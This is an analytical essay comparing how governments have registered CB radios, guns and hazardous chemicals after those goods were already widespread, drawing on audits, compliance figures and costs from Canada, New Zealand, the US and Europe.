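CB licensing was early by the usual measures. It covered the service from its first day, when sets were expensive and few people owned them. Yet by 1975 the FCC was calling the situation chaotic.

A CB owner gained very little by applying for a licence. A broadcaster's licence kept rivals off its channel, but everyone with a CB set shared the same 23 channels, licensed or not. GAO surveyed business users whose licences were about to expire and received 339 usable replies. Of those who answered each question, 62% got through on the first attempt half the time or less, and 31% did not intend to renew. Crowding was driving away the people for whom the FCC had designed the service, and a licence did nothing to relieve it.

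Applying for a licence also carried a risk, because the FCC could fine only licensed operators. When it caught someone without a licence, it normally sent a warning letter, since criminal prosecution was too severe for all but the worst cases. GAO concluded that a licensed user was more likely to be penalised than an unlicensed one who had committed the same offence. Someone who knew the rules might well have chosen not to apply.

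Either kind of offender was hard to catch. The law required operators to give their call signs, but many used nicknames such as Silver Fox and Mule Skinner. Failure to identify a station made up a quarter of the violations that the FCC cited in fiscal 1974. Truckers used CB to warn each other of police radar, so anonymity was part of the attraction for them. The FCC had planned 13 travelling enforcement teams but could afford only four, and locating one offender with direction-finding equipment took up to an hour. Between 1972 and 1974 the FCC assessed $488,000 in fines and collected about $106,000, or 22%.

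Officials considered requiring every CB transmitter to carry a device that sent out its own identification code, something like a number plate. In a letter to GAO, the FCC's chairman, Richard Wiley, listed the limits of this plan. The rule would not apply to sets already in use, many of whose makers had gone out of business, so it would take six to eight years before most transmitters carried the device. Some owners would tamper with it. And the FCC would still have to register each transmitter, and register it again at every resale, to link the code to the current owner.

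Amateur radio is a useful comparison because the same agency ran it under the same law. The FCC kept licensing amateurs during and after the CB boom. There were far fewer of them, and their clubs had encouraged members to obey the rules since before the First World War. An amateur licence also gave access to frequencies that CB users could not lawfully use. Both services had licences early, so timing can't explain why only amateur licensing lasted. The speed of CB's growth is probably part of the reason, since amateur numbers took two decades to reach 30,000, while CB gained 400,000 licences in six months.

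### Approving the equipment instead

In September 1982 Congress allowed the FCC to authorise CB without individual licences, and the FCC ended them in April 1983. Applications had already fallen sharply by then. GAO's *FCC Can Further Improve Its Licensing Activities* (1983) shows about 2.9 million applications for CB and radio-control licences in fiscal 1978, and fewer than half as many the year after. CB applicants had to give little more than a name and address. The FCC expected abolition to save about ten staff-years of work, at a time when it spent some 500 a year on applications of all kinds. It probably gave up the list more because it had found so little use for it than because it could no longer handle the work.

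The FCC still controls the equipment. It now states that nobody needs an individual licence to operate a CB station, but that the transmitter must be a model it has certified. Users may go by any name on the air, but they may not raise the transmitter's power or attach an amplifier. They must end each conversation within five minutes, wait at least a minute before starting another, and give priority to emergencies.

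Certification, also known as type approval, moves most of the work from millions of owners to far fewer manufacturers. The FCC tests or reviews a design once, and every unit built to that design should stay within the limits on power and frequency, no matter who buys it or how often it changes hands. Other personal radios, including walkie-talkies and radio-controlled cars, mostly follow the same model, as ARRL's *FCC Personal Radio Service Revisions Will Affect GMRS, FRS, CB* (2017) explains. Britain's *Wireless Telegraphy Act 1949* likewise let the Postmaster General exempt whole classes of radio equipment from licensing.

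This approach suits harms that come from an object's design. A set that can't exceed a certain power is unlikely to block an aircraft's radio, whoever uses it. The approach works less well when owners can alter the design cheaply. In the mid-1970s, an amplifier that multiplied a CB set's power by about ten cost less than $85. The FCC banned the sale and use of such amplifiers in January 1975, but the ban could not remove those already in people's homes.

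Type approval also doesn't help with harms that depend on who has the device or what that person intends to do with it. A certified radio works equally well for a stranded motorist and a burglar's lookout. The FCC could order manufacturers to stop selling CB sets, but if it wanted owners to dismantle the ones they already have, it would have no list of owners to contact.

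## What happens when a state registers guns that people already own?

When Canada's Parliament voted in December 1995 to register every rifle and shotgun in the country, Canadians already owned several million of them. Canada had registered handguns since 1934 but had not registered ordinary hunting guns in peacetime. Guns are close to the worst case for late registration because they stay in use for decades and, unlike cars, are rarely in public view, where someone could check a number.

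Canada's new Firearms Act required every owner to have a licence by 1 January 2001 and every gun to be registered by 1 January 2003. The Department of Justice told Parliament that the work would cost C$119 million over five years and that fees would bring in C$117 million, leaving a net cost of C$2 million. The actual net cost to March 2005 was C$946 million, according to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Canadian Firearms Program* (2006). Both figures include licensing, which meant screening every applicant for risks to public safety, although people often quote them as the cost of the long-gun register alone.

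The same staff often did both jobs, so nobody can divide the early spending between them with much confidence. The best guide is the C$25 million annual cap that the government put on registration spending in 2004. By 2006 the whole programme received C$82.3 million a year, so registration took at most about 30%. Its share may have been higher earlier, while contractors were building the database.

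### What drove the overrun

Lower fee revenue accounts for only about 2% of the overrun. Owners had paid C$99 million by March 2005, about C$18 million less than forecast in 1995. Nearly all the rest of the overrun was extra spending. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Department of Justice — Costs of Implementing the Canadian Firearms Program* (2002) describes several causes but doesn't estimate how much each one cost, partly because the auditors found the department's accounts so poor that they stopped checking them.

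One cause was that officials had badly underestimated the paperwork. They first expected to spend C$5.50 on each licence and C$4.60 on each registration. In 1996 they raised these estimates to C$23.75 per licence and C$16.28 for registering an owner's first gun. They had also expected mistakes in 20% of licence forms and 40% of registration forms, but about 90% of forms had errors or gaps, and staff had to contact far more owners than planned. Many owners could not supply the technical details that police wanted for classifying old guns. The department later admitted that it had asked for more detail than it needed to classify most types of gun.

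Provincial opposition added to the cost. The federal government had planned for provincial officials to screen applicants, but five provinces, including Alberta and British Columbia, opted out, so it had to build its own administration there. Alberta also challenged the law in court with the support of five other provinces, and lost in 2000. The department conceded in its performance report, which the Standing Committee on Public Accounts' *Twenty-Fourth Report* quotes, that these disputes had "seriously impaired the basic design model".

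Contractors began building the registry's computer system before the government had settled the rules the system would apply, and by 1999 officials had ordered more than 1,000 changes. Changing one field on a form could take three to six months and cost millions of dollars. In 2001 the department decided to replace the system, which was then three years old. By 2006 the auditors expected the replacement to cost at least C$90 million, about a third of it because of delays.

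A government could mismanage a computer project whether it registers owners early or late, but a late start makes mistakes more expensive because there are more existing owners to register. Canada underestimated the cost of a licence by C$18.25, which comes to about C$45 million across an estimated 2.46 million owners. The same error would have cost about C$46,000 across the roughly 2,500 car owners New York re-registered in 1903.

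### Compliance at the Canadian deadlines

Most Canadian gun owners waited to apply. By 1999, after the first year of applications, about 6% of the estimated three million owners had applied for a licence and fewer than 3% of the estimated seven million guns were in the register. Officials expected a rush just before the deadline, so they simplified the forms, advertised heavily and issued temporary licences. The agency running the programme later estimated that almost 90% of owners had complied with the licensing rules. It left the estimate out of its next annual report because the underlying information was going out of date.

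The share of guns registered is much less certain. *Identifying the Value of Firearm Registration* (Loan, 2019), a consultant's paper in favour of registers, reports estimates from 30% to 90%. Officials struggled to estimate how many guns there were to register. In 2000 they cut their estimate from 7 million to 5.9 million, and a year later they were using 7.9 million. Five million registered guns would have meant a rate of 85% if there were 5.9 million guns and 63% if there were 7.9 million.

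To get more guns into the register before the deadline, the government also accepted vaguer descriptions of them. Staff planned to correct each entry when the gun next changed hands, with volunteers such as dealers and club members inspecting it, so a gun that stayed with the same owner might never be checked. From October 2004 they checked almost 142,000 guns for the first time, and had to correct the make in 12% of cases, the firing action in 9% and the serial number in 3%. These errors made the register less reliable for identifying a particular gun found at a crime scene, but only 0.1% of the guns were in the wrong legal class, so it was good enough to decide which licence an owner needed.

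The older Canadian register was in no better condition, even after sixty years of registration. It listed about 1.2 million handguns and other restricted or prohibited weapons, but a 1994 study for the Department of Justice found many of its records outdated or wrong, so officials could not simply copy them into the new system. The new law required owners to register these guns again by 2003. Three years later, about half were still missing from the new system. Some of their owners had presumably died, moved away or sold the guns, and others may have seen no reason to report what the police already had on file.

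Parliament abolished the long-gun register in 2012 and ordered officials to destroy its records, but kept registration for handguns and other restricted guns. Loan attributes the decision largely to cost overruns, even though a formal evaluation in 2010 had found the firearms programme cost-effective. The government had spent the start-up money long before then, so if the 2004 cap still held, abolition could save at most C$25 million a year, and probably less because handgun registration continued.

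### New Zealand's first register wears out

New Zealand registered guns much earlier. According to *A Turning Point for Firearms Regulation* (Swinton, 2019), its Arms Act of 1920 required owners to register their weapons and dealers to record their sales, and within 12 years police had records of about 200,000 guns. Guns were not a new technology in 1920 and were already common on farms. But the country now has well over a million, so most of them arrived after registration had become the norm.

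Starting early did not keep the register accurate. Police kept the papers for rifles and pistols in 16 separate offices, and owners often forgot to report a change of address. Parliament exempted shotguns in 1930, partly because the paperwork was straining police resources. In 1967 police set out to visit every owner and check the entries, but gave the work a low priority. Six years later they estimated they needed another 11 years to finish, by which time the first entries they had corrected would be out of date again. They had found at least one error in 66% of the entries they had checked.

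Police told a later inquiry that a register has little value unless somebody checks each owner's guns every two or three years, according to a passage quoted by the New Zealand Deerstalkers' Association, a hunters' group that opposes full registration. The 1967 project was on a seventeen-year pace, so checking that often would have taken roughly six to eight times as many staff.

An internal police report in 1982 recommended ending registration. It argued that a register would neither prevent nor help to solve crimes, that people who commit shootings would not register, and that the money would be better spent on vetting owners. Parliament agreed, and the Arms Act 1983 replaced most registration with a licence for life. By the end of 1985 police had issued 290,000 licences, about 30,000 of them to people they had no record of as gun owners. Some may have been buying their first gun, but others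 had probably owned one for years without registering it. Police did not compare the new licences with the old papers, so they could not tell how many people were in each group.

### Thorp's 90%

In 1997 Sir Thomas Thorp, a retired judge, reviewed New Zealand's gun law for the police minister. His *Review of Firearms Control in New Zealand* (Thorp 1997) recommended bringing back registration, combined with three-year licences that would list each gun. He expected registration mainly to make owners take more responsibility for their guns, and thought this justified spending about NZ$2 million a year. But he argued that the benefits would be considerably smaller unless at least 90% of guns were registered.

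The threshold makes more sense for some uses than for others. Partial coverage still helps police trace stolen guns, as it does with cars. It is much less useful to an officer about to knock on a door, who can't safely assume that someone with no listed guns has none. It also does little to deter owners from selling to criminals, since they can sell guns that were never listed. Nothing special happens at exactly 90%, so Thorp's figure is best read as a judgement about when police could start to rely on the absence of an entry.

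Governments did not act on his recommendation for two decades. In March 2019 a gunman murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch. At the time, police kept records only of pistols, military-style semi-automatics and other restricted weapons, and nobody had a record of how many guns New Zealanders legally owned, according to the Royal Commission of Inquiry into the Christchurch attack's *The extent to which evaluation is called for*. Parliament then voted for a new register, which opened on 24 June 2023.

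### Registering a few owners at a time

The final deadline for the new register is in mid-2028, but most owners have to register sooner. Someone who buys a gun has 30 days to register it and every other gun they possess, according to TheLawyerMag's *Government releases regulations for the first comprehensive Digital Firearms Registry*. Applying for a new licence, selling a gun, moving house and, since June 2025, buying ammunition all trigger the same requirement. Registration is free. Officials therefore receive registrations over five years and avoid most of the rush that Canada created by setting a single date.

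New Zealand also had a big advantage over Canada, which had to license its owners and register their guns at almost the same time. New Zealand had already been licensing owners for forty years, so it knew who they were, though not what guns they had, and could threaten to take away licences they valued. The existing licensing system probably matters more than the difference in dates.

By June 2026, New Zealand's register included 138,115 of 219,955 licence holders (63%) and 683,435 firearms, according to New Zealand Police's *NZ gaining a complete picture of all lawfully-held firearms* (2026). In May 2025 it had covered 36% of holders. Officials need to add about 3,400 people a month to finish on time, and they added roughly 4,100 a month over the previous year. They could still fall behind, because New Zealand Government's *Regulatory Impact Statement Purchase of ammunition as an activating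 circumstance* expected licence renewals to peak in 2026, and people who have neither renewed a licence nor bought anything in five years may be the hardest to reach.

Most of the remaining owners have probably broken no rule yet, so the 63% is not a compliance rate. The Firearms Safety Authority (2025), which ran the register until September 2026, reported that about 99% of those who registered after one of these events did so on time. That figure excludes anyone who moved house or bought a gun and never registered. More encouragingly, about 24,000 people, 29% of those registered by then, had signed up before they had to.

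Dealers will be the last to register their guns, although registration at sale usually starts with them. The government deferred their duty to register their own stock to 2027, and the Firearms Safety Authority's *Firearms Pānui* (2026) now gives the date as 2029. The guns they sell still enter the register because buyers have to report their purchases.

Accuracy has been a problem again. The Firearms Safety Authority says around one in three registered guns has needed a manual correction or update, and about 1.7% of entries are duplicates. Duplicates can arise when a gun's owner and the person storing it both register it, or when a buyer enters a second-hand gun as if it were new to the system. The one-in-three figure is not directly comparable with the old register's 66% error rate, because staff found and corrected most of the recent errors within three years, with inspectors matching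 entries to gun safes at licence renewals, whereas the old errors had built up over decades.

The register has also survived a change of government. Nicole McKee, who became the minister in charge of gun law in 2023, had campaigned to abolish it. Her party, ACT, still opposes it but could not persuade its coalition partners. The Arms Act 2026 keeps the register but stops the regulator from adding information that the regulations don't require (New Zealand Government, *Better firearm laws locked and loaded*, 2026). The Act also moved the register from the police to a new regulator in September 2026. Loan had advised against such a move, arguing that Canada's costs rose partly because it gave the work to a new body that lacked the experience to manage a large computer project. New Zealand's regulator, however, took over a system that was already running.

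As in Canada, critics and supporters quote very different costs. The NZ Herald reports an estimate that the register costs NZ$8.5 million a year to operate. In the Otago Daily Times' *Firearm registration laws not hitting system's intended targets*, Chaz Forsyth, a former president of a shooters' association, puts the set-up funding at NZ$408 million over four years. His figure appears to include staff who work on firearms control generally, so, like Canada's C$946 million, it is probably a poor guide to the cost of registration.

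### How many guns are there to find?

Police expect the register to hold 1.1 million guns by mid-2028, assuming that owners who have yet to register have about five guns each, as registered owners do. Estimates of how many guns New Zealanders own differ by hundreds of thousands, so it is unclear whether 1.1 million would meet Thorp's 90%.

The most detailed estimate of how many guns New Zealanders own is by an analyst at the regulator. Okur (2025), in *Estimation of Civilian-held Firearms in New Zealand*, started from Thorp's estimate of one million guns in 1996, added 638,994 later imports and subtracted 61,441 guns that owners handed in after the Christchurch attack, which gives about 1.58 million. Okur also gives a version that subtracts 1% for guns lost or worn out, but only once. The researchers Okur cites mean 1% a year, which would reduce the total to about 1.27 million using the same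 import figures.

| Estimate of the stock | Number of guns | Share covered by 1.1 million entries |
|---|---|---|
| Police, upper estimate for 2014 | 1.2 million | 92% |
| Okur's data, with 1% lost every year | about 1.27 million | 87% |
| Police policy staff, 2019 | 1.36 million | 81% |
| Okur, with no losses except the guns handed in | 1.58 million | 70% |
| Forsyth's upper estimate, plus 200,000 illicit guns | 1.8 million | 61% |

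The register could therefore pass Thorp's test or miss it by a wide margin with the same number of entries. The losses are also guesswork. A specialist at the Small Arms Survey, a research institute in Geneva, told Okur that no particular loss rate has a scientific basis.

A shortfall wouldn't necessarily mean that owners had disobeyed, because Okur counts every gun that entered the country lawfully, including those now held by people without a licence, who can't register them. The number of licence holders also fell by about 9,000 between May 2025 and June 2026. Some former holders will have sold their guns, but others may have kept them after their licences lapsed, which would raise the official percentage while making the list less complete.

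### Machine guns and ordinary rifles in the United States

The United States has no national register of ordinary guns, but it has registered machine guns since 1934. The National Firearms Act, which Congress passed after years of gangland shootings, also covered silencers and short-barrelled rifles and shotguns. It gave existing owners 60 days to register and taxed each later transfer at $200, about the price of a new Thompson submachine gun. Few civilians owned machine guns then, and the tax helped keep the number low.

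In 1986 Congress barred civilians from acquiring newly made machine guns, which fixed the supply of lawful ones. Collectors now commonly pay more than $10,000 for a gun that would cost a small fraction of that to make, and most of the price is for the registration. Owners have an unusually strong reason to keep their register entries correct, because an owner who loses the paperwork or sells without reporting it risks prison and destroys most of the gun's value.

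Even so, the list was far from complete for its first few decades. When Congress opened a one-month amnesty in 1968, owners registered tens of thousands of weapons. Some were types that the law had only just begun to cover, but others had been illegal for years. Nobody knows how many stayed unregistered, so there is no reliable compliance rate for machine guns either.

Several states have since tried to register a much more common type of gun. After a gunman killed 26 people at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut in 2012, New York and Connecticut banned the sale of many semi-automatic rifles and let people keep the ones they had if they registered them by a deadline in 2014. New York's state police had recorded about 44,500 guns by mid-2015, and released the figure only after a lawsuit. Gun-industry estimates put the number of guns covered by the law in New York at around a million,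 which would imply a compliance rate of about 4%. But owners could also comply by selling the rifle out of state or removing the features that brought it under the law, and the count would not include those rifles.

Connecticut received about 50,000 registrations. Press estimates of how many rifles remained unregistered ranged from 50,000 to 350,000, so between one in eight and one in two were registered.

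Illinois passed a similar law in 2023. By the deadline of 1 January 2024, just under 30,000 people had filed a declaration, out of about 2.4 million with the state card needed to own any gun. Opponents pointed out that this was little more than 1%, but most card holders may own nothing the law covers. If one in ten owned something it covers, the compliance rate would be about 12%, and if one in four did, about 5%. Like New Zealand, Illinois knew the name of nearly every lawful gun owner but didn't know which of them had to register.

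All three state registers probably missed a large share of the guns. Owners had little to gain by registering, apart from avoiding a penalty that seemed unlikely, and some feared that confiscation would follow. The federal register covers machine guns, which are rare and expensive, and listing a gun makes it more valuable. The government also registered machine guns while few people owned them, so the effect of timing can't be separated from the effect of these other differences.

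### Did the registers help?

Canadian police searched the long-gun register an average of 18,555 times a day in 2012, up from 1,813 in 2003, according to figures that Loan collected. In a government survey, 74% of general-duty officers said the results had been useful in major operations, and 69% said that searches influenced how they responded to a call. These figures show that officers found the register convenient, but they don't measure how often a search changed what happened.

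Canada's 2010 evaluation found that 46.5% of the ordinary rifles and shotguns that police recovered from crime scenes were registered. Police could trace these guns, but not the rest, to a last lawful owner, whether that person was a suspect, a victim of theft or somebody who had sold the gun illegally. A register can therefore help police even if, as critics often object, criminals don't register their guns. Forsyth makes a similar objection about New Zealand, arguing that nearly all armed offenders there have no licence, so a register of licence holders targets the wrong people.

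It is much harder to tell whether registers reduce deaths, because governments usually introduce them together with licensing. Quebec's public health institute credited Canada's gun laws with preventing about 300 deaths a year, 250 of them suicides, but did not try to estimate the register's share. Statistics Canada said it could not isolate the effect of either the register or the wider programme.

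Loan looks for a clearer test in the years after Canada ended its long-gun register in 2012. Violent crime involving guns fell by a third between 2009 and 2013, then rose 42% by 2017. Break-ins to steal guns rose from 743 in 2013 to 1,116 in 2016. The timing suggests that ending the register may have contributed, but the figures for violent crime include handguns, which remained registered throughout. If handgun crimes drove the increase, ending the long-gun register can't have been the main cause.

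Researchers at Johns Hopkins University examined licensing and registration separately by tracing guns that police had recovered in 27 American cities to the state where a dealer first sold them. Where state law required neither, 84.2% of the guns were first sold in the same state. The share was 74.2% with registration alone, 69.5% with licensing alone and 33.7% with both. This fits the idea that a register works mainly by making licensed owners answerable for the guns they pass on. But states with both policies tend to have other strict gun laws too, and the study measured where criminals got their guns, not how much gun crime they committed.

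In 1996 New Zealand's police told Thorp's inquiry that universal registration would bring no significant gains, but by May 1997 the police commissioner was writing in its favour. Doone (1997) argued in *Firearms Control Review*, much as Giffords does, that owners take more care with guns that police can trace. A 2025 Ministry of Justice review found early signs that the new register was improving public safety and judged it cost-effective, according to the regulator's summary, but also asked for better monitoring data.

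New Zealand may eventually provide better evidence than Canada, because it licensed owners for forty years before adding a full register. If fewer guns pass from licensed owners to criminals after 2023, the introduction of licensing can't be the reason. Researchers will still have to allow for the tighter rules that followed the Christchurch attack and the new offences in the 2026 Act.

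## How do states keep track of chemicals that are used up and resold?

A farmer who buys a tonne of fertiliser in March has usually spread it by May, whereas a rifle can stay in one family for fifty years. A register of fertiliser owners would therefore be out of date before officials had finished compiling it. Chemicals also carry no serial numbers, so once a merchant has split a tonne into forty sacks or a mixer has blended it with something else, nobody can match a sack to a delivery. Fertiliser has a great many buyers, and most have ordinary reasons for wanting it.

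Legislators have therefore mostly put duties on businesses instead of listing owners. Some laws make sellers record each sale, and others make the operators of large sites declare what they produce or store. Like equipment approval for CB radios, this moves the work from a large group to a smaller one.

Starting to record sales late also does less damage, because owners use up most of what they bought before it began within a few seasons. But the recording never ends, because the same farmers buy more every spring.

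### A poison book in every shop

Arsenic was already a household product when Parliament first regulated it across the United Kingdom in 1851. *A "Pennurth of Arsenic for Rat Poison"* (Bartrip, 1992) lists wallpaper, candles, toys and sheep dip among its uses. Grocers sold it, and some country druggists reckoned they sold more than a ton a year. Coroners in England and Wales reported 540 deaths by poisoning in 1837 and 1838, 185 of them from arsenic, and their returns were incomplete. The coroner for Dorset complained that it was often impossible to do justice because sellers did not have to record when they sold poison and to whom.

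Ireland's *Apothecaries' Hall Act, 1791* required anyone who sold less than a pound of arsenic to enter the sale in a book for the buyer to sign. The *Sale of Arsenic Regulation Act 1851* required sellers to record the quantity, the date, the stated purpose and the buyer's name, address and occupation before handing over the arsenic. Both seller and buyer had to sign the record, and a buyer whom the seller didn't know had to bring a witness who knew them both. Sellers also had to colour small quantities with soot or indigo, which made arsenic easier to notice in food. The maximum penalty was £20, the same as under the 1791 Act.

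These records were scattered across thousands of shops. The Act did not require sellers to send their entries anywhere, and it did not provide for anyone to inspect the books. After a suspicious death, the police could look up the buyer only if they found the right shop and the shopkeeper had recorded the sale.

Many shopkeepers apparently did not comply with the Arsenic Act of 1851. In 1857 the toxicologist Alfred Taylor said he had never heard of a penalty under the Act, although a druggist in Accrington had paid a £5 fine. By 1864 Taylor was calling it "a dead letter, so far as the public safety is concerned". The better druggists did not sell arsenic over the counter, and the grocers and village shopkeepers who did were ignoring the rules and selling it uncoloured. Bartrip also concludes that the Act had little effect, but finds no way to measure how many sellers complied.

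Taylor blamed the sellers and did not cite old stocks of arsenic in people's sheds. The late start probably mattered instead because arsenic had become an ordinary grocery by 1851, with far more sellers than anyone could supervise. In the 1850s Britain had about 25,000 drug sellers, of whom only about 2,500 belonged to the Pharmaceutical Society, which wanted to restrict the trade to qualified people.

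The Pharmacy Act 1868 reduced the number of lawful sellers by allowing only qualified pharmacists to sell many poisons. The Pharmaceutical Society had wanted this monopoly since the 1840s and had supported the Arsenic Act partly as a step towards it. Once the Pharmacy Act passed, the society prosecuted unqualified sellers to protect its members' trade, and so provided the enforcement the law had lacked. As Friedman's theory would suggest, rivalry within the trade helped to turn registration into licensing.

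### Purchase logs for cold medicine

The United States built a similar system for the ingredients of illegal drugs, which first covered wholesalers and was later extended to pharmacies. The Chemical Diversion and Trafficking Act of 1988 required firms that made, imported or distributed certain chemicals to identify their customers, keep records and report suspicious orders to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). A 1993 law also required firms that handled the most sensitive chemicals to register with the DEA. Because the DEA could refuse to register a firm, registration was in practice a licence.

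The 1988 Act exempted finished medicines, and illegal drug makers turned to cold remedies. Congress narrowed the exemption during the 1990s. The Combat Methamphetamine Epidemic Act of 2005 then required shops to keep some cold medicines behind the counter or in a locked cabinet, check each buyer's identity, limit how much one person could buy and log each purchase.

Closing large suppliers had a big but brief effect. In 1995 the DEA shut down two firms that may have supplied more than half of the ingredients for methamphetamine made in the United States. Carlos Dobkin and Nancy Nicosia found in *The War on Drugs* (2009) that the drug's price tripled and amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by half. The price returned to its old level within four months, and admissions had nearly returned to theirs within eighteen.

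Restrictions on cold medicine had a similar history. According to a 2013 GAO review, police discoveries of methamphetamine laboratories and their waste fell by more than two-thirds between 2004 and 2007, as state and federal limits took effect, and then roughly doubled by 2010. Each shop kept its own log, so one person could buy the legal maximum in several shops, and organisers paid groups of people to do this. Many states then linked their pharmacies electronically to block sales over the limit. GAO found that this helped the police but had not reduced the number of laboratories. Oregon and Mississippi required a prescription instead, and GAO thought this had probably contributed to a fall in the number of laboratories in both states.

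Production also moved abroad. By 2019 American police were finding fewer than 1,000 laboratories a year, yet the DEA reported that methamphetamine was cheap, pure and easy to obtain because Mexican criminal groups were supplying it. Mexico banned the main medicinal ingredient in 2008, but producers there switched to other starting materials. The American rules probably spared many neighbourhoods the fires and toxic waste of home laboratories, but seem to have had little lasting effect on the drug's supply.

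### A fertiliser register that never opened

In 1995 a bomber used ammonium nitrate, a common fertiliser, to attack a federal building in Oklahoma City, killing 168 people. In December 2007 Congress ordered the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to register people who buy and sell the chemical. A final rule was due on 27 December 2008, according to the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Long Awaited Ammonium Nitrate Security Regulations Announced*.

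The department did not even publish a proposal until August 2011. That proposal, DHS's *Ammonium Nitrate Security Program* (2011), was also a licensing scheme in practice. Buyers and sellers would each apply for a number, and officials would check applicants against the government's terrorist database, normally within 72 hours. At each sale, the seller would verify the buyer's number and identity and keep a record for two years.

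DHS expected between 64,950 and 106,200 buyers, including farms, golf courses and mines, but only 2,486 to 6,236 sellers. It estimated that the programme would cost $300 million to just over $1 billion over ten years, with a central figure of $671 million. Checks at the point of sale would make up 55% to 80% of the total, far more than registration. The central figure comes to about $96 million a year, or roughly $1,100 for each buyer. Most of that would recur for as long as people bought the fertiliser.

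The department calculated that the programme would be worth its cost if it prevented one attack on the scale of Oklahoma City about every 14 years. The calculation does not estimate how effective the programme was likely to be. Even if governments eliminated the threat from homemade bombs, terrorists could turn to vehicles, guns or knives, according to the National Academies' *Reducing the Threat of Improvised Explosive Device Attacks* (2018).

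Businesses and others who commented on the early plans mostly wanted registration to be simple. Some favoured a website, while others said many users had no computer and would have to buy one or travel to register. Several expected the price of ammonium nitrate to rise, which could push farmers towards other fertilisers. Congress had also told DHS to decide what percentage of ammonium nitrate a mixture must contain to be regulated, a question that hardly arises with cars.

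Members of Congress were still pressing for rules in 2015, according to Medill National Security Zone's *Congress pushes for rules on explosive fertilizer* (2015). In 2019 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of DHS now responsible, invited comments on a technical study, according to its *Ammonium Nitrate Security Program (ANSP)*. In September 2025 the Federal Register's *Unified Agenda of Federal Regulatory and Deregulatory Actions* (2025) listed the programme under "Long-Term Actions". This label means an agency expects to take no action in the next 12 months, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Second Trump Administration Releases First Unified Agenda, Listing Upcoming Regulations*.

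By then, nearly 17 years had passed since the deadline. The cost of checking so many routine purchases is a more likely reason for the delay than existing stock, though it would not explain why DHS took more than three years to publish a proposal. Existing stock can't explain the delay because the law covered sales and transfers and did not require anyone to track down fertiliser that farmers already had.

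### Europe removes the public from the market

A 2013 European Union regulation let member states ban sales to the public of certain explosives precursors, which are ordinary chemicals that people can misuse to make explosives, or issue licences to buy them. For a few of these chemicals, states could instead let people buy if the seller registered the transaction. Regulation 2019/1148, which has applied since February 2021, removed the registration option. Members of the public can no longer buy restricted products above set concentrations unless their country offers a licence.

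Businesses can still buy these products, and farmers buying for their work count as businesses. Sellers must check who the customer is, what trade they are in and how they plan to use the product, and keep these details for 18 months. They must also report suspicious transactions within 24 hours. Excluding most private buyers leaves sellers with fewer people to check. Households also lose little where a weaker product does the same job, whereas a ban on private cars would rarely be so easy to live with.

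There is little evidence of how well these rules work. In a 2017 report on the earlier regulation, the European Commission found that smaller amounts of these chemicals were on the market and that authorities were better able to investigate suspicious purchases. Neither finding shows how many attacks the rules prevented.

### Declaring factories instead of users

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, concentrates on large plants to check that civilian industry is not making weapons. It sorts the chemicals of most concern into three schedules. Schedule 1 contains chemical weapons and closely related chemicals with almost no peaceful use, and the treaty tightly limits how much of them a country may hold. Schedule 2 contains chemicals with some commercial uses, and Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry makes in large volumes.

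The declaration threshold is higher for chemicals with more ordinary trade. A site must declare a Schedule 3 chemical if it makes more than 30 tonnes of it in a year. For most Schedule 2 chemicals the threshold is one tonne, and it also applies to sites that process or consume the chemical. Many other large plants must declare too, even if they handle no scheduled chemicals, because they might be able to make them.

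Each government collects these declarations every year and passes them to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. About 5,000 industrial sites are open to its inspectors. In the years before the Covid pandemic, the OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections a year, an average of about one visit per site every 20 years. Inspectors visit the riskiest sites much more often.

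The list is short because the treaty leaves out nearly all users. By DHS's lower estimate, the United States has about 13 times as many buyers of one fertiliser as the world has sites open to OPCW inspectors. Factories are also hard to hide or move, and their operators usually deal with regulators already. American chemical companies supported ratification partly to protect their exports, because the treaty restricts trade in scheduled chemicals with countries that have not joined.

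A quantity threshold suits the Chemical Weapons Convention because an army needs chemical weapons by the tonne. It would have been useless against Victorian poisoners, who needed only a little arsenic, and the Arsenic Act instead exempted wholesale trade and applied its strictest rules to small sales. Proposals to register only large AI clusters assume, as the convention does, that danger grows with quantity.

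The treaty therefore offers much less protection against a small group that stays below the thresholds. It also depends on governments to declare honestly. A member that suspects another of cheating can demand a challenge inspection at short notice, but no member did so in the treaty's first 25 years.

### The American site list lapses

In 2007 DHS took a similar approach to preventing terrorism through the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards. Sites reported their holdings of listed chemicals, and officials identified those at high risk, mainly from the quantities and concentrations they held. As of 2023, about 3,200 of some 45,000 American sites that made, used or stored hazardous chemicals were considered high-risk, according to GAO's *Chemical Security*, an audit published in September 2026.

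High-risk sites had to meet 18 security standards and have their staff checked against the terrorist watchlist. CISA vetted about 500,000 people and found 13 who were on the list. It spent around $500,000 a year on this, far less than the expected cost of the fertiliser programme. The $500,000 doesn't include what companies spent.

The programme ended because its legal authority expired on 28 July 2023, not because owners opposed it. The House of Representatives had voted 409 to 1 to renew it, and industry worried about the risks of losing it, according to Axios' *So long CFATS for now* (2023). But Senator Rand Paul blocked a quick vote in the Senate. In November 2023, Murray, CISA's associate director for chemical security, wrote in *Resilience in a Time of Uncertainty* that the lapse had left the country without a regulatory chemical security programme for the first time in 15 years.

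Congress had not revived the programme by September 2026. CISA can no longer require sites to report their chemicals, so it has no dependable way to learn about new high-risk sites or to take sites off its list once they have cleared their stock. When GAO asked to review the data collected before the lapse, CISA no longer kept them readily accessible, and the auditors judged them too unreliable to use. CISA had 214 active staff working on chemical security at the end of fiscal 2024 and 52 a year later.

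Companies can still get some voluntary help from a CISA programme called ChemLock, but the agency has cut most of its on-site assessments. The administration's 2026 budget proposed abolishing the programme, according to a passage quoted in Chemical Facility Security News' *Reader Comment* (2026). GAO recommended that CISA at least offer voluntary checks against the watchlist, which companies can't consult themselves. DHS rejected the recommendation in August 2026.

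CISA has not formally assessed how the lapse affected security, so it is unclear how much the risk of an attack has changed. But just over three years after the duty to report ended, auditors could not use the data the programme had gathered over about 16 years. A new programme would probably have to start by collecting reports from every site again.

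## Did registering drones just before a sales boom work?

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US civil aviation regulator, timed its drone register to get ahead of sales. In late 2015 it expected Americans to buy 1.6 million small drones for recreation that year, half of them in the last three months. It published a registration rule on 16 December and opened an online register on 21 December, four days before Christmas, when many new owners would receive their drones.

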